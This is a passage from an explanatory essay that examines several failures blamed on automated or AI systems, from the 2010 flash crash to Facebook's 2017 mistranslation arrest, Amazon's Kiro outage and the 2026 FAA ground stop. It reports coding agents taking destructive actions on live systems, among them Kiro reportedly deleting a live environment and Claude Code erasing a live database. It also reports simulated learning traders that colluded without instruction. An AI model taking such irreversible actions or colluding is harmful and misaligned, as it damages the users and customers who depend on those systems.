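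The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found in its *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction* (2016) that, over several years, the E-mini fell by an average of slightly more than one price step while Sarao's program was running. In the crash, it fell by roughly 200 steps. Sarao also cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. The court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash. He accepted that finding in a settlement, without a trial, and promised not to deny it in public, so no defence lawyer challenged it in court.

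FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary, goes further and argues that Sarao's spoofing on 6 May did not cause the crash because he spoofed habitually. But he ran his spoofing program for more than four hours that day, while the court's totals imply an average of no more than about half an hour per trading day. Habitual spoofing can also contribute to a crash when other conditions change. Sarao probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, though nobody has shown that the crash would not have happened without him.

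### Three causes for one crash

The regulators' staff compared the fund company's order with the one earlier occasion when the company had sold at least as many E-minis in a day. That time, the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, against about 20 minutes on 6 May. The comparison suggests that the execution rule was the cause.

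Kirilenko and colleagues compared high-frequency traders' behaviour on 6 May with their behaviour on the three days before, and found little difference. This comparison draws attention to the structure of the market, in which no intermediary had a duty to keep buying or could hold more than a fraction of a very large order. Prosecutors, who compared Sarao's trading with lawful trading, concluded that he had manipulated the market.

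What investigators look for also affects which causes they find. In Treasury & Risk's *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015), James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, said that the investigators had every E-mini order from that day but did not look for spoofing because they were not thinking about it. CFTC commissioner Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

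### Whether any of the programs was AI

All the automated trading programs were AI systems in the broad sense, but the two that investigators described in detail were not AI in the narrow sense, which requires learning or search. The fund company's program followed a fixed percentage that a person had chosen. Sarao emailed programmers to request each feature of his program, such as a "cancel if close function", and turned the program on and off with a mouse click. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists both the fund company and Sarao as having deployed "an AI system".

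Less is known about the high-frequency firms because only their trades are on record, not their code. Some may well have used AI in the narrow sense to derive their trading rules from past prices. As with the Soviet warning software, this would matter only if rules written by hand would have reacted differently, and so far nothing suggests that they would. Kirilenko and colleagues called their summary for general readers *‘Flash Crash’: The first market crash in the era of algorithms and automated trading*. Kirilenko and two other researchers later used a program that certainly did learn from data to check how they had sorted the traders.

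Automation did matter. The company's earlier sale suggests that a person watching the price, or a program with a price limit, would have sold more slowly. But the term "automated trading" already covers this, and calling the software AI explains nothing more about the crash. It may even mislead readers into thinking the program was too complicated to understand, when its whole rule can be stated in one sentence.

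### Knight Capital's old code

A second trading accident involved a broken program. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. In 2005 Knight had moved a section of code in its order router, which broke a function that the firm no longer used but had not removed. In July 2012 it installed new code in the router, but according to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders meant for the new code triggered the old function on that server. The function could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

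In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* adds that an internal system had sent staff 97 automated emails about the router, but nobody acted on them in time.

Knight's loss began as a component failure, because the router did not do what the firm meant it to do. Installing the new code correctly, or deleting the old function, would have prevented it. The 2010 crash was a system accident, in which the fund company's program, the high-frequency traders' programs and even Sarao's spoofing software largely worked as their owners intended, but together helped cause a collapse that none of the owners had planned. An engineer could have tested each program separately and found no fault in any of them.

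The distinction is less clear when human failures are included. Knight's staff overlooked warnings and the firm had no control that stopped the orders quickly, so its organisation failed as well as its router. Neither accident required machine learning.

### Pauses and limits on orders

The CME's pause on 6 May applied only to its own market. In the stock market, firms and exchanges had their own pauses and limits, which took effect at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people cannot see the field. Within months, the SEC approved a trial that paused trading in a stock everywhere if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The trial began with the S&P 500 companies and soon expanded to the 1,000 stocks in a broader index and some funds. It had paused about a dozen stocks by October 2010.

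Berman warned that such measures treat the symptom. A pause gives buyers time to return, but it does not stop anyone from sending an order too large for the market. The SEC's market access rule, also adopted in 2010, deals with orders earlier by requiring brokers to control the financial and other risks of their access to the market. The rule already applied when Knight had its accident, but the firm's controls were too weak to comply. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule* describes the 2013 settlement as the first time the SEC enforced the rule.

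Because pauses respond to prices and access controls respond to orders, both work the same way whether the orders come from a person, a fixed rule or a learned model. Regulators did not have to define AI before introducing either measure.

### What traders that learn could change

The lesson of 2010 may not carry over to markets where many programs learn. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several well-informed traders used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and favors those that have brought higher rewards. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They still learned to hold back from competing with one another, and made higher profits than competing traders would have.

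The researchers found two ways this happened. In some markets, the programs learned to treat certain price moves as a sign that a rival had traded too aggressively, and to respond by trading aggressively themselves, which made restraint worthwhile for all of them. In others, a few unlucky losses taught the programs to avoid aggressive trading altogether, although it would have been profitable on average. Explaining this does require a property specific to AI, because the programs learned the strategy in training and no programmer wrote it. Pauses and order limits would probably not stop it, since each order could be small and prices could stay calm.

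Collusion of this kind makes markets less efficient, which is a different harm from a crash. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility of a crash more directly in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), warning that trading models might learn that they profit from periods of market stress and then act to make such periods more likely. Sarao did something similar on purpose when he moved prices to profit from the swings, and prosecutors could use his emails to prove his intent. A firm whose model had learned to do the same in training might have no such emails, and its staff might not know what the model was doing.

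The simulation is much simpler than a real market, and the committee was describing a risk rather than an event. Fixed rules can also destabilise a market, as the fund company's program did. But to detect learned collusion or manipulation, regulators would have to test how the models behave together. Nobody needed such tests to understand the program's rule, which was to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume.

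## The mistranslated post that led to an arrest in 2017

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's translation software had mistranslated his morning greeting as a threat. The software was AI even in the narrow sense, since it had learned from data, which nobody has shown of the programs behind the 1983 alarm or the 2010 crash. The police also skipped a check that would have taken a minute, which is a strong reason to blame the institution too.

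### The post and the arrest

The man worked on a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. On 15 October he posted a photo of himself there, smiling with a coffee and a cigarette beside a bulldozer, with a short greeting in Arabic. Facebook translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Police arrested him "on suspicion of incitement", a spokeswoman confirmed to Magid (2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*). The bulldozer made police more suspicious because attackers had used such vehicles before. According to Gizmodo, police questioned him for several hours before releasing him.

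The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported the arrest on 22 October. *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), an entry on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Haaretz's key finding that no Arabic-speaking officer read the man's post before the arrest. Magid writes that police noticed the mistake only while interrogating him, but does not say whether an officer read the Arabic or the man explained it. The police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested and then released someone. They would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's details, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The claim that nobody read the original therefore comes from one newspaper, though it is hard to see how an Arabic speaker could have read the greeting and still approved the arrest.

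It is also unclear how the police came across the post. Israeli security frequently monitors Palestinians' accounts, as Pink notes in *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’*. One commenter on Language Log suspected that monitoring software had searched English translations for alarming words. If that guess is right, the mistranslation caused the software to flag the man's post and then misled the officers who looked at it.

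Facebook apologised to the man and his family. Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager, told Gizmodo that such mistakes "might happen from time to time" and that the company had taken steps to address "this particular issue". He did not explain what had gone wrong.

### How the software chose its words

Facebook had announced about ten weeks earlier that neural networks now produced all its translations, as Meyer (2017) reported in *AI Techniques Now Power All Facebook Translations*. Until then it had also used phrase-based programs, which translate a few words at a time using statistics from existing translations. Facebook said the new system took account of the whole source sentence and wrote the translation one word at a time.

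Such a system gives every possible translation a probability. If *x* is the source text and *y* is a translation made up of the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, then

p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × p(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*) × …

Each factor is the network's estimate of how likely a word is to come next, based on its training data. The program cannot try every sentence, so it keeps a handful of promising beginnings, extends each one, and outputs the most probable complete sentence it has found.

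A model's top-ranked translation may still be improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "hurt them" a probability of 0.22, "good morning to them" 0.20, and hundreds of other phrases the remaining 0.58. It outputs "hurt them", which looks the same on the screen as a translation with a probability of 0.95. Facebook may have measured this uncertainty. The Alternative Daily's *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017), not a strong source, reports that Facebook displayed a translation automatically when the system was confident in it, with an option to view the original. Readers saw no confidence score, but they did see a link inviting them to rate the translation, which is of little use to someone who cannot read the original.

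The greeting was hard to translate. Commenters on Language Log identified it as a single word, *ysabbihhum*, apparently short for a colloquial blessing that means "may God make them spend the morning well". They proposed several explanations for the error. Changing one letter gives "slaughter them", and dropping one gives a form that can mean "hurt them". One commenter found a rare dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack by morning". Facebook has not confirmed any of these explanations. Its engineers wrote that the program looked up words unknown to the network in a word list, which it had also built from training data, so the error could have come from the list instead of the network.

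Arabic dialects often cause such errors. For *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024), Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan collected about 800 fluent but dangerously wrong Google translations of Arabic tweets about mental health. Around a third of the errors came from dialect. The software consistently took the Gulf Arabic for "I want" to mean "my father", so "I want to die now" became "My father is now dead". It also turned a wish to die and "be released" into a threat to "kill you". The researchers searched for bad translations, so their collection does not show how common such errors are.

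### Why a wrong translation can look right

A simple dictionary program replaces each word separately. If a word is missing from its dictionary, the program leaves a gap or the foreign word, and the result usually reads badly enough to make a reader suspicious. Neural systems learn from large amounts of text what a natural sentence looks like, and they can produce one even when they have barely used the source.

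Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) measured this in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a neural system and a phrase-based one on German and English medical texts, then tested both on software manuals, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. One of the researchers judged 100 sentences of each kind without knowing which system had translated them. Both systems did badly on the unfamiliar material, but 35% of the neural translations were wrong and at least partly fluent, compared with 4% of the phrase-based ones. In one case the neural system turned the German for "But be subtle about it" into a sentence about patients with kidney problems. The phrase-based system also learned from data, so fluent error is characteristic of neural translation, not of all AI in the narrow sense.

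Readers are poor at guarding against fluent mistranslations. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people a series of machine translations, each followed by a human version. One group saw a clumsy translation among the good ones, and another saw a fluent one with the wrong meaning. People reacted strongly to the clumsy translation and were much less concerned about the misleading one, even though they had seen the correct version. The researchers had expected the misleading translation to damage trust more. The study was a pilot with one example of each kind, and the participants had nothing at stake.

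The contrast with a dictionary is weaker in the case of the arrest, because the post was a single word and had no grammar to garble. A dictionary program that listed the rare sense "to attack by morning" might have produced an equally readable threat. Saadany and colleagues found that errors in tweets of one or two words were the most dangerous, because readers had no context to help them recover the meaning. It was also partly bad luck that Facebook's error made sense. A commenter on Language Log put the same word into Google Translate and got "Become them", which would not have alarmed anyone.

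### The case against the software and the case against the police

The best argument for calling the mistranslation an AI failure is that the error came from what Facebook's system had learned from millions of examples. Nobody had written a rule that turned a greeting into a threat, so an engineer reading the program line by line would have found no mistake to correct. Knight Capital's engineers, by contrast, could trace its trading loss to an old function and the server that still ran it.

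Some software engineers still treat the mistranslation as an ordinary reliability problem. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019) cites the arrest as a reason to test translation software automatically. Its method compares the translations of similar sentences and flags unexpected differences in structure. This can catch errors without anyone understanding the network, though a one-word post would have given it little structure to compare.

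The case against the police is simpler. They had the original text, and an Arabic speaker would have caught the error within a minute. Instead, they arrested a man on the basis of a tool that Facebook had built for reading friends' posts. Their behaviour fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. This bias is even more dangerous when soldiers use software to choose targets. One classification in the AI Incident Database obscures the officers' part by rating the system's autonomy as "High", which it defines as no human involvement in carrying out the action. That is true of displaying the translation, but officers decided on the arrest and made it.

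Which cause seems more important depends on what the case is compared with. The translation explains why police arrested this man and not another worker who had wished his friends good morning. But Facebook produced many bad translations that led to no arrest. A commenter on Language Log complained that for months it had translated a Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas", which only annoyed people. The mistranslation of the "good morning" post led to an arrest because officers acted on it without reading the original.

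### A careless interpreter in its place

Suppose the police had instead relied on a careless human interpreter who misread one letter of the post and reported "slaughter them". They might have made the same arrest. Most people would have blamed the interpreter and the officers who failed to get a second opinion, and nobody would have looked for a new kind of failure. On this comparison, the arrest was an ordinary failure of policing.

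The comparison leaves out several differences. An interpreter would have seen the photo of a smiling man with a coffee, whereas Facebook's engineers listed using a post's photo in translation as future work. Officers could also have asked an interpreter how sure he was, and he might have looked again, but with Facebook's software they had nobody to ask. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar point about asylum interviews, where machine translation cannot detect confusion or hesitation.

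Fluency is better evidence of understanding in a human translator than in software, although a careless interpreter's mistake would also have read fluently. Someone who translates a sentence into natural Hebrew has usually understood it, and someone who has not will often hesitate. A neural system can produce fluent Hebrew because it was trained on plenty of Hebrew, even if it was trained on little Palestinian dialect. Officers who were used to human interpreters could easily misjudge such a system.

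Scale also matters. In 2017 Facebook's system made 4.5 billion translations a day. If one in a million had been dangerously wrong, that would have been 4,500 a day, and a model tends to repeat its mistake whenever the same word comes up. Free translation also lets officers who know no Arabic monitor Arabic posts. Without it, they might have had no translation at all, in which case the man would probably have gone on with his work.

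### Translation failures since then

The best measurements come from hospitals. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families, divided into 148 sections. Both professional translators and a neural system from Microsoft translated every section into four languages. Other professionals then scored the translations without knowing which were the machine's. The table gives the share of sections with errors serious enough to affect care and the average fluency score out of 5.

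| Language | Serious errors, AI | Serious errors, professional | Fluency, AI | Fluency, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 3.82 | 4.20 |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 3.01 | 3.70 |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 3.02 | 3.91 |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 2.08 | 3.79 |

Some of the errors read fluently, such as "changes in poetry" for "changes in sensation" after surgery, and "test tube" for a feeding tube. But the software was least fluent in Somali, where it was also most dangerous, so a reader would have had some warning. Professionals made serious errors too, so whether a professional in the software's place would also have failed depends heavily on the language.

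A different system may do much better. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese. Developers can also reduce fluent errors through training. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that language models very rarely invent translations when given natural text, and that its training method removed 96% of these errors on average. The method needs a program that can detect such errors in each language, so it may be unavailable for the languages that need it most.

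In asylum cases, a fluent mistranslation can make an applicant appear to be lying. An Afghan woman told American officials in interviews that she had gone through an event alone. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, an automated tool changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, and a judge rejected her claim over the discrepancy. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes another applicant who reported abuse by "mi jefe", a colloquial Spanish term for one's father, which software translated as "my boss". The group says its translators helped win both cases. These are individual stories from an organisation that supplies human translators, and nobody has published an error rate for asylum cases.

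Police have also trusted translations that were obviously broken. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes how a Pennsylvania trooper used Google Translate in 2018 to ask a Spanish speaker for permission to search his luggage and car. One of the man's answers came out as something about "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper carried on, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. A court threw out the evidence, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2021. The trooper can't have been misled by fluent output, and a more fluent system would not have made him use the forms.

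Checks can fail even when the translation is sound. In *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), a British asylum appeal decided in October 2026, a witness had used ChatGPT to translate his letter from Arabic. The appellant's solicitors filed the letter with the chatbot's offer to adapt the wording still at the end, and the judge noticed it. Nobody in the case identified an error in the translation, and the witness said that his daughter had compared the English with his Arabic original.

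## Two outages: AI involved but denied, and AI blamed without evidence

Facebook apologised for its mistranslation, so the dispute about the 2017 arrest is over how much the error mattered. Amazon, by contrast, denied that AI was the cause when one of its cloud services went down in December 2025 after engineers let an AI agent change it. In November 2026, a communications failure stopped flights from taking off across the United States. A cabinet secretary suggested that AI was behind it, but the official investigation found a badly installed router and a faulty cable.

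### Kiro and the December outage

In July 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and software, launched Kiro, a coding agent that can make changes to software as well as suggest them. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes in December 2025, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the programs and settings on which a service runs. The outage that followed lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

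Deleting and rebuilding an environment is often sensible in cloud computing, because software can build a fresh copy from a written description. Hardly anyone notices the interruption on a test system, but customers of a live system lose the service until the new copy is running.

Amazon replied that the outage was "user error, not AI error" and that AI tools were involved only by coincidence. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" because somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions). By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon therefore called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

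The phrase "AWS outage" overstates what happened. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's two mainland China regions, out of 39 regions worldwide. Amazon says that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It called the interruption "brief" but gave no figure to replace the 13 hours.

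TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement did not confirm or deny the central allegation either, that Kiro had deleted a live environment. But Amazon did dispute the Financial Times's report of at least two outages involving the company's AI tools, calling the claim about a second one "entirely false".

A second engineer usually has to approve a change to a live system. Amazon's new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems), so the engineer who used Kiro evidently did not need anyone else's approval. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", the tool should not have had so much access without peer review.

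### Testing the "user error" argument

Amazon's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The engineer's permissions were too broad.
2. Any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem with those permissions.
3. Therefore AI did not cause the outage.

Nobody disputes that the permissions were too broad. But Kiro's default setting explains little unless Amazon also says whether that setting was still on in December. If Kiro asked for authorisation and the engineer gave it, a person made the final decision, perhaps without reading the request carefully. If the engineer had turned the requests off, Kiro may have carried out the deletion without anyone considering it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some programmers give agents this freedom because it saves time.

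The claim that any tool "could" have done the same is true but weak, because the person or program using the permissions still chooses which of the permitted actions to take. Amazon's wording is also ambiguous, since the "same issue" that could occur with any tool might mean a misconfigured role or the deletion of a live environment. The claim is obviously right about a misconfigured role. For the deletion, it matters how often an engineer with the same task and permissions would have chosen to delete the environment.

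Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that engineers and agents each make 100,000 changes to live systems, and that this many of the changes wrongly delete an environment:

| | Engineer makes the changes | Agent makes the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | 0 | 0 |
| Broad permissions | 1 | 50 |

Narrowing the permissions prevents every deletion, so the broad permissions are a cause. But with broad permissions, using the agent makes a deletion fifty times as likely, so the agent's choice is a cause too. Nearly all the deletions in the "agent" column needed both. Amazon compares broad permissions with narrow ones, but a company deciding whether to give Kiro its engineers' work needs to compare the agent with the engineers.

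The actual rates at which engineers and agents delete live environments are unknown. If they are the same, the use of Kiro was a coincidence, like the earlier speeding of Lipton's driver. It was also a coincidence if the engineer had already decided to delete the environment and used Kiro only to carry that out. But the Financial Times' sources say that Kiro chose to delete it. An engineer who knew that customers were using the service would probably have tried to repair it without taking it down for hours.

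If those sources are right, part of the explanation is specific to AI. As with Facebook's mistranslation, no person wrote the harmful step. Kiro generated the deletion while working on another task.

Amazon's argument is much stronger as advice about what to repair. Narrow permissions and a second engineer's approval would probably have prevented the outage whether a person or an AI proposed the deletion, and AWS can introduce both without understanding why Kiro took that action. The argument is also a fair reply to the claim that Kiro bypassed its restrictions, since its permissions allowed the deletion.

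The amount of work agents do also matters. AWS managers set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and tracked how many employees adopted it. Even if an agent were no more likely than an engineer to choose deletion, it could make far more changes in a day, so any mistake someone had made in setting the permissions would have more chances to cause damage.

A similar accident happened to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website. A small setup mistake on his new laptop left the software unable to distinguish the live site from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course material, which he later recovered with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and execute the changes. He doesn't sell a coding agent, so his account is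 good evidence that users contribute to such accidents. But he blamed his reliance on the agent, whereas Amazon treats the agent as irrelevant.

### The deleted reference to AI

In March 2026 Amazon held a "deep dive" meeting after several outages of its shopping website and app, which were separate from the Cost Explorer outage. CNBC and the Financial Times saw an internal document for the meeting that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference was removed before the meeting.

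Amazon told Nolan that this was a "regular weekly operations meeting". It has also said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that "the cause was unrelated to AI" in that incident too. In its account, a team made a user error, which spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed.

The deletion may be innocent, since early drafts about an accident often contain guesses that later evidence rules out. Managers may also have wanted to hide an embarrassing admission. Either way, the original wording shows that someone inside Amazon, writing for colleagues rather than the public, thought AI-assisted changes were among the causes of several incidents.

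Amazon's explanation again contrasts AI error with user error, but the same failure may involve both. If an AI tool produces faulty code and an engineer accepts it without checking, both have made an error. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide. Radar and radio had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air all landed safely, and departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it led to more than 16,000 cancellations, according to AFP's *How a router installation in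 rural Arkansas brought US air travel to*.

Officials first said that new technology had overloaded old equipment, as Funk and Weissert reported that day in *Trump administration blames ‘overloaded’ systems for ground stop*. Sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* similarly said that a network update had caused a reboot, a crash and then the outage.

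The FAA added detail over the weekend. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that about 1,000 connection attempts were reaching the network every four to five seconds. The excess traffic came from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. When L3Harris blocked both sites, the network stabilised. The FAA then turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble had begun and on about 60 similar ones.

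Two fuller explanations followed. On 30 November L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that recently switching one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. It had asked the manufacturer to change the software. CNN's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026) noted that the FAA had not yet confirmed this.

The next day the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the agency had completed its own analysis. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) gives his account. Technicians had tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. On 13 November the technician again had trouble configuring it, because the fibre line had a fault he did not know about, and he "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper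 line, and the flood spread through the network until controllers hundreds of miles away were losing radar and radio. Bedford said he was surprised that one device in such a remote place could do this.

Bedford stressed the installation and the line, while L3Harris stressed the routers, but the two accounts are largely consistent. The router incompatibility may have been harmless until somebody forced a router onto a faulty line. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that inadequate monitoring of the network had also contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

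None of these findings involves AI. An AI tool could have written part of the routers' software, but nobody has offered evidence that one did, and the known faults are enough to explain the flood.

### How AI came under suspicion

Three days before the stop, the FAA had extended SMART, an AI-supported planning tool, to the whole country. The tool cost $875 million and comes from the startup Air Space Intelligence. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion and suggest other routes. Specialists near Washington send its recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers to consider (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*).

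During the stop, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about the timing, and he replied, "We're looking at that" (Tangermann, 2026, *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*). The startup denied any connection. By that evening, the FAA had ruled out SMART as the cause (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Mullin also said nothing indicated a link.

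On Monday Mullin changed his mind. Microsoft and several banks had also had outages, and the Fox News host Sean Hannity asked him whether people were right to suspect AI. Mullin said he had spoken to "one guy in the tech industry", whom he would not name. This man believed that AI was writing and repairing code too fast for older programs to cope, so that each repair changed something else, like alterations to a house. "That kind of makes sense to me," Mullin said (Tangermann, 2026, *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*). Duffy called the situation a "head-scratcher" (Carter, 2026, *Mullin says expert blamed AI for outages as Duffy calls situation ‘head-scratcher’*).

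Mullin's source described how AI could cause outages, but Mullin did not name any AI program that had changed the systems that failed. The source's description of one change upsetting everything else fits what happened at El Dorado. But a technician made that change by installing a router, and networks could fail this way long before software could repair itself.

Suspicion of SMART was more reasonable at first. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) counts this as only the second nationwide stop since the 2001 attacks. At two stops in 25 years, the chance of one beginning within three days of any particular date is roughly 1 in 1,500, so the coincidence was worth investigating. But the same odds apply to everything else that changed in the air traffic system that week, and something in it is nearly always changing. L3Harris alone had upgraded thousands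 of sites over the years.

Evidence other than timing suggests that SMART did not cause the outage. The flood came from two remote sites and ended when L3Harris blocked them. According to the FAA, SMART does not feed data into the air traffic control system, so it had no obvious way to start the flood. Installers had also failed to get the El Dorado router working three weeks before SMART went nationwide. Failures in the FAA's computers could ground flights across the country without SMART, as in January 2023, when flights stopped after a system that sends notices to pilots failed.

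### Why the belief spread

On 17 November, the technology writer Faine Greenwood thought AI was unlikely to have caused the stop directly, but that huge numbers of people believed it had and would keep believing it whatever the evidence showed. *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop* (Greenwood, 2026) attributes this belief to technology companies, which had spent years telling the public that AI was immensely powerful and dangerous, and to the government, which had boasted about using it, including in a fact sheet on SMART published three days before the stop. It argues that people who took these messages seriously then blamed AI for the next big failure.

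Greenwood also blames the way official news reaches people. Emergency updates often appear only on social media, among false reports and accounts that impersonate the government, so someone stranded at an airport has trouble finding out what happened with a router in Arkansas.

This explanation is plausible, but Greenwood says only that the belief is likely to be widespread and doesn't measure it. Hart and Honoré's account of abnormality suggests a simpler explanation that could also be true. People can blame only the unusual things they know about, and SMART had been in the news for weeks, while hardly anyone outside the FAA and L3Harris knew about the router. Even people who had never heard a technology company's warnings might therefore have blamed the new AI system.

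Greenwood also considers whether AI could make outages more common indirectly. Organisations may have used AI as an excuse to lay off people who understood their systems, or rushed security updates for fear of attacks by AI agents. But the findings so far about El Dorado concern a router that L3Harris was installing while moving the network from copper to fibre, and nobody has linked that work to AI-related layoffs or security fears.

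### Who gains from each explanation

Amazon has a reason to clear Kiro, which it sells by subscription and wants its own engineers to use. Blaming the user protects the product, and in a customer's accident it might also shift legal responsibility. But in December the user was an Amazon employee, so the company had to admit that its own access controls had failed. It also blamed a bug in its own automation software for a more damaging outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo.

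Other people benefit when AI is blamed. A story about an AI agent that deletes its employer's system attracts more readers than one about a misconfigured role. Amazon employees who dislike the 80% target have a reason to tell reporters about Kiro's mistakes. Firms that sell tools for checking code benefit from doubts about AI-written code, and they produce some of the statistics. SonarSource, which sells a code scanner, surveyed 1,100 developers and found that 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. CodeRabbit, a code-review company, found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human-written code. Both findings may be right, but independent researchers should repeat the studies.

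The interests in the ground stop were more mixed. The government wanted money to replace old equipment, and after the stop Duffy nearly doubled his request for the FAA to $50 billion. Blaming the old network helped that request, and the FAA did attribute the instability to it and "not its modernization efforts", in Halldale's summary. That explanation is incomplete, because the flood began while a contractor was installing new equipment. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy also asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris, though the department conceded that the FAA should have had better oversight.

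The evidence supports the FAA's and Air Space Intelligence's denials that SMART was to blame. Those denials deserved suspicion because both organizations wanted to clear SMART, just as Amazon wanted to clear Kiro. But the best evidence comes from L3Harris, which had more to gain than anyone from blaming SMART because Duffy had publicly accused it of incompetence. L3Harris instead blamed routers in a network that it ran itself.

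The investigation cleared SMART of causing this outage, but it did not show that SMART's advice is safe. In October, House Democrats had asked Congress's auditors to examine SMART because they worried that it might invent safety-critical information and that front-line staff had had little say in its design. Investigating a router could not resolve those concerns, which require tests of SMART's recommendations. If the FAA had accepted Mullin's theory, it might have switched off SMART and left the broadcast function running on about 60 similar routers.

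No outside witness like L3Harris has described the Cost Explorer outage. Amazon could settle most of the dispute by publishing Kiro's log for that day. The log should show what task the engineer gave Kiro, whether Kiro proposed the deletion, and whether it asked for permission first.

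## The strike on a school in Minab in 2026

American missiles destroyed a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. The FAA explained November's ground stop in under three weeks, but by late November the Pentagon had still published no findings about the strike. In the meantime people blamed a language model, human analysts, a targeting platform and the commanders who approved the target.

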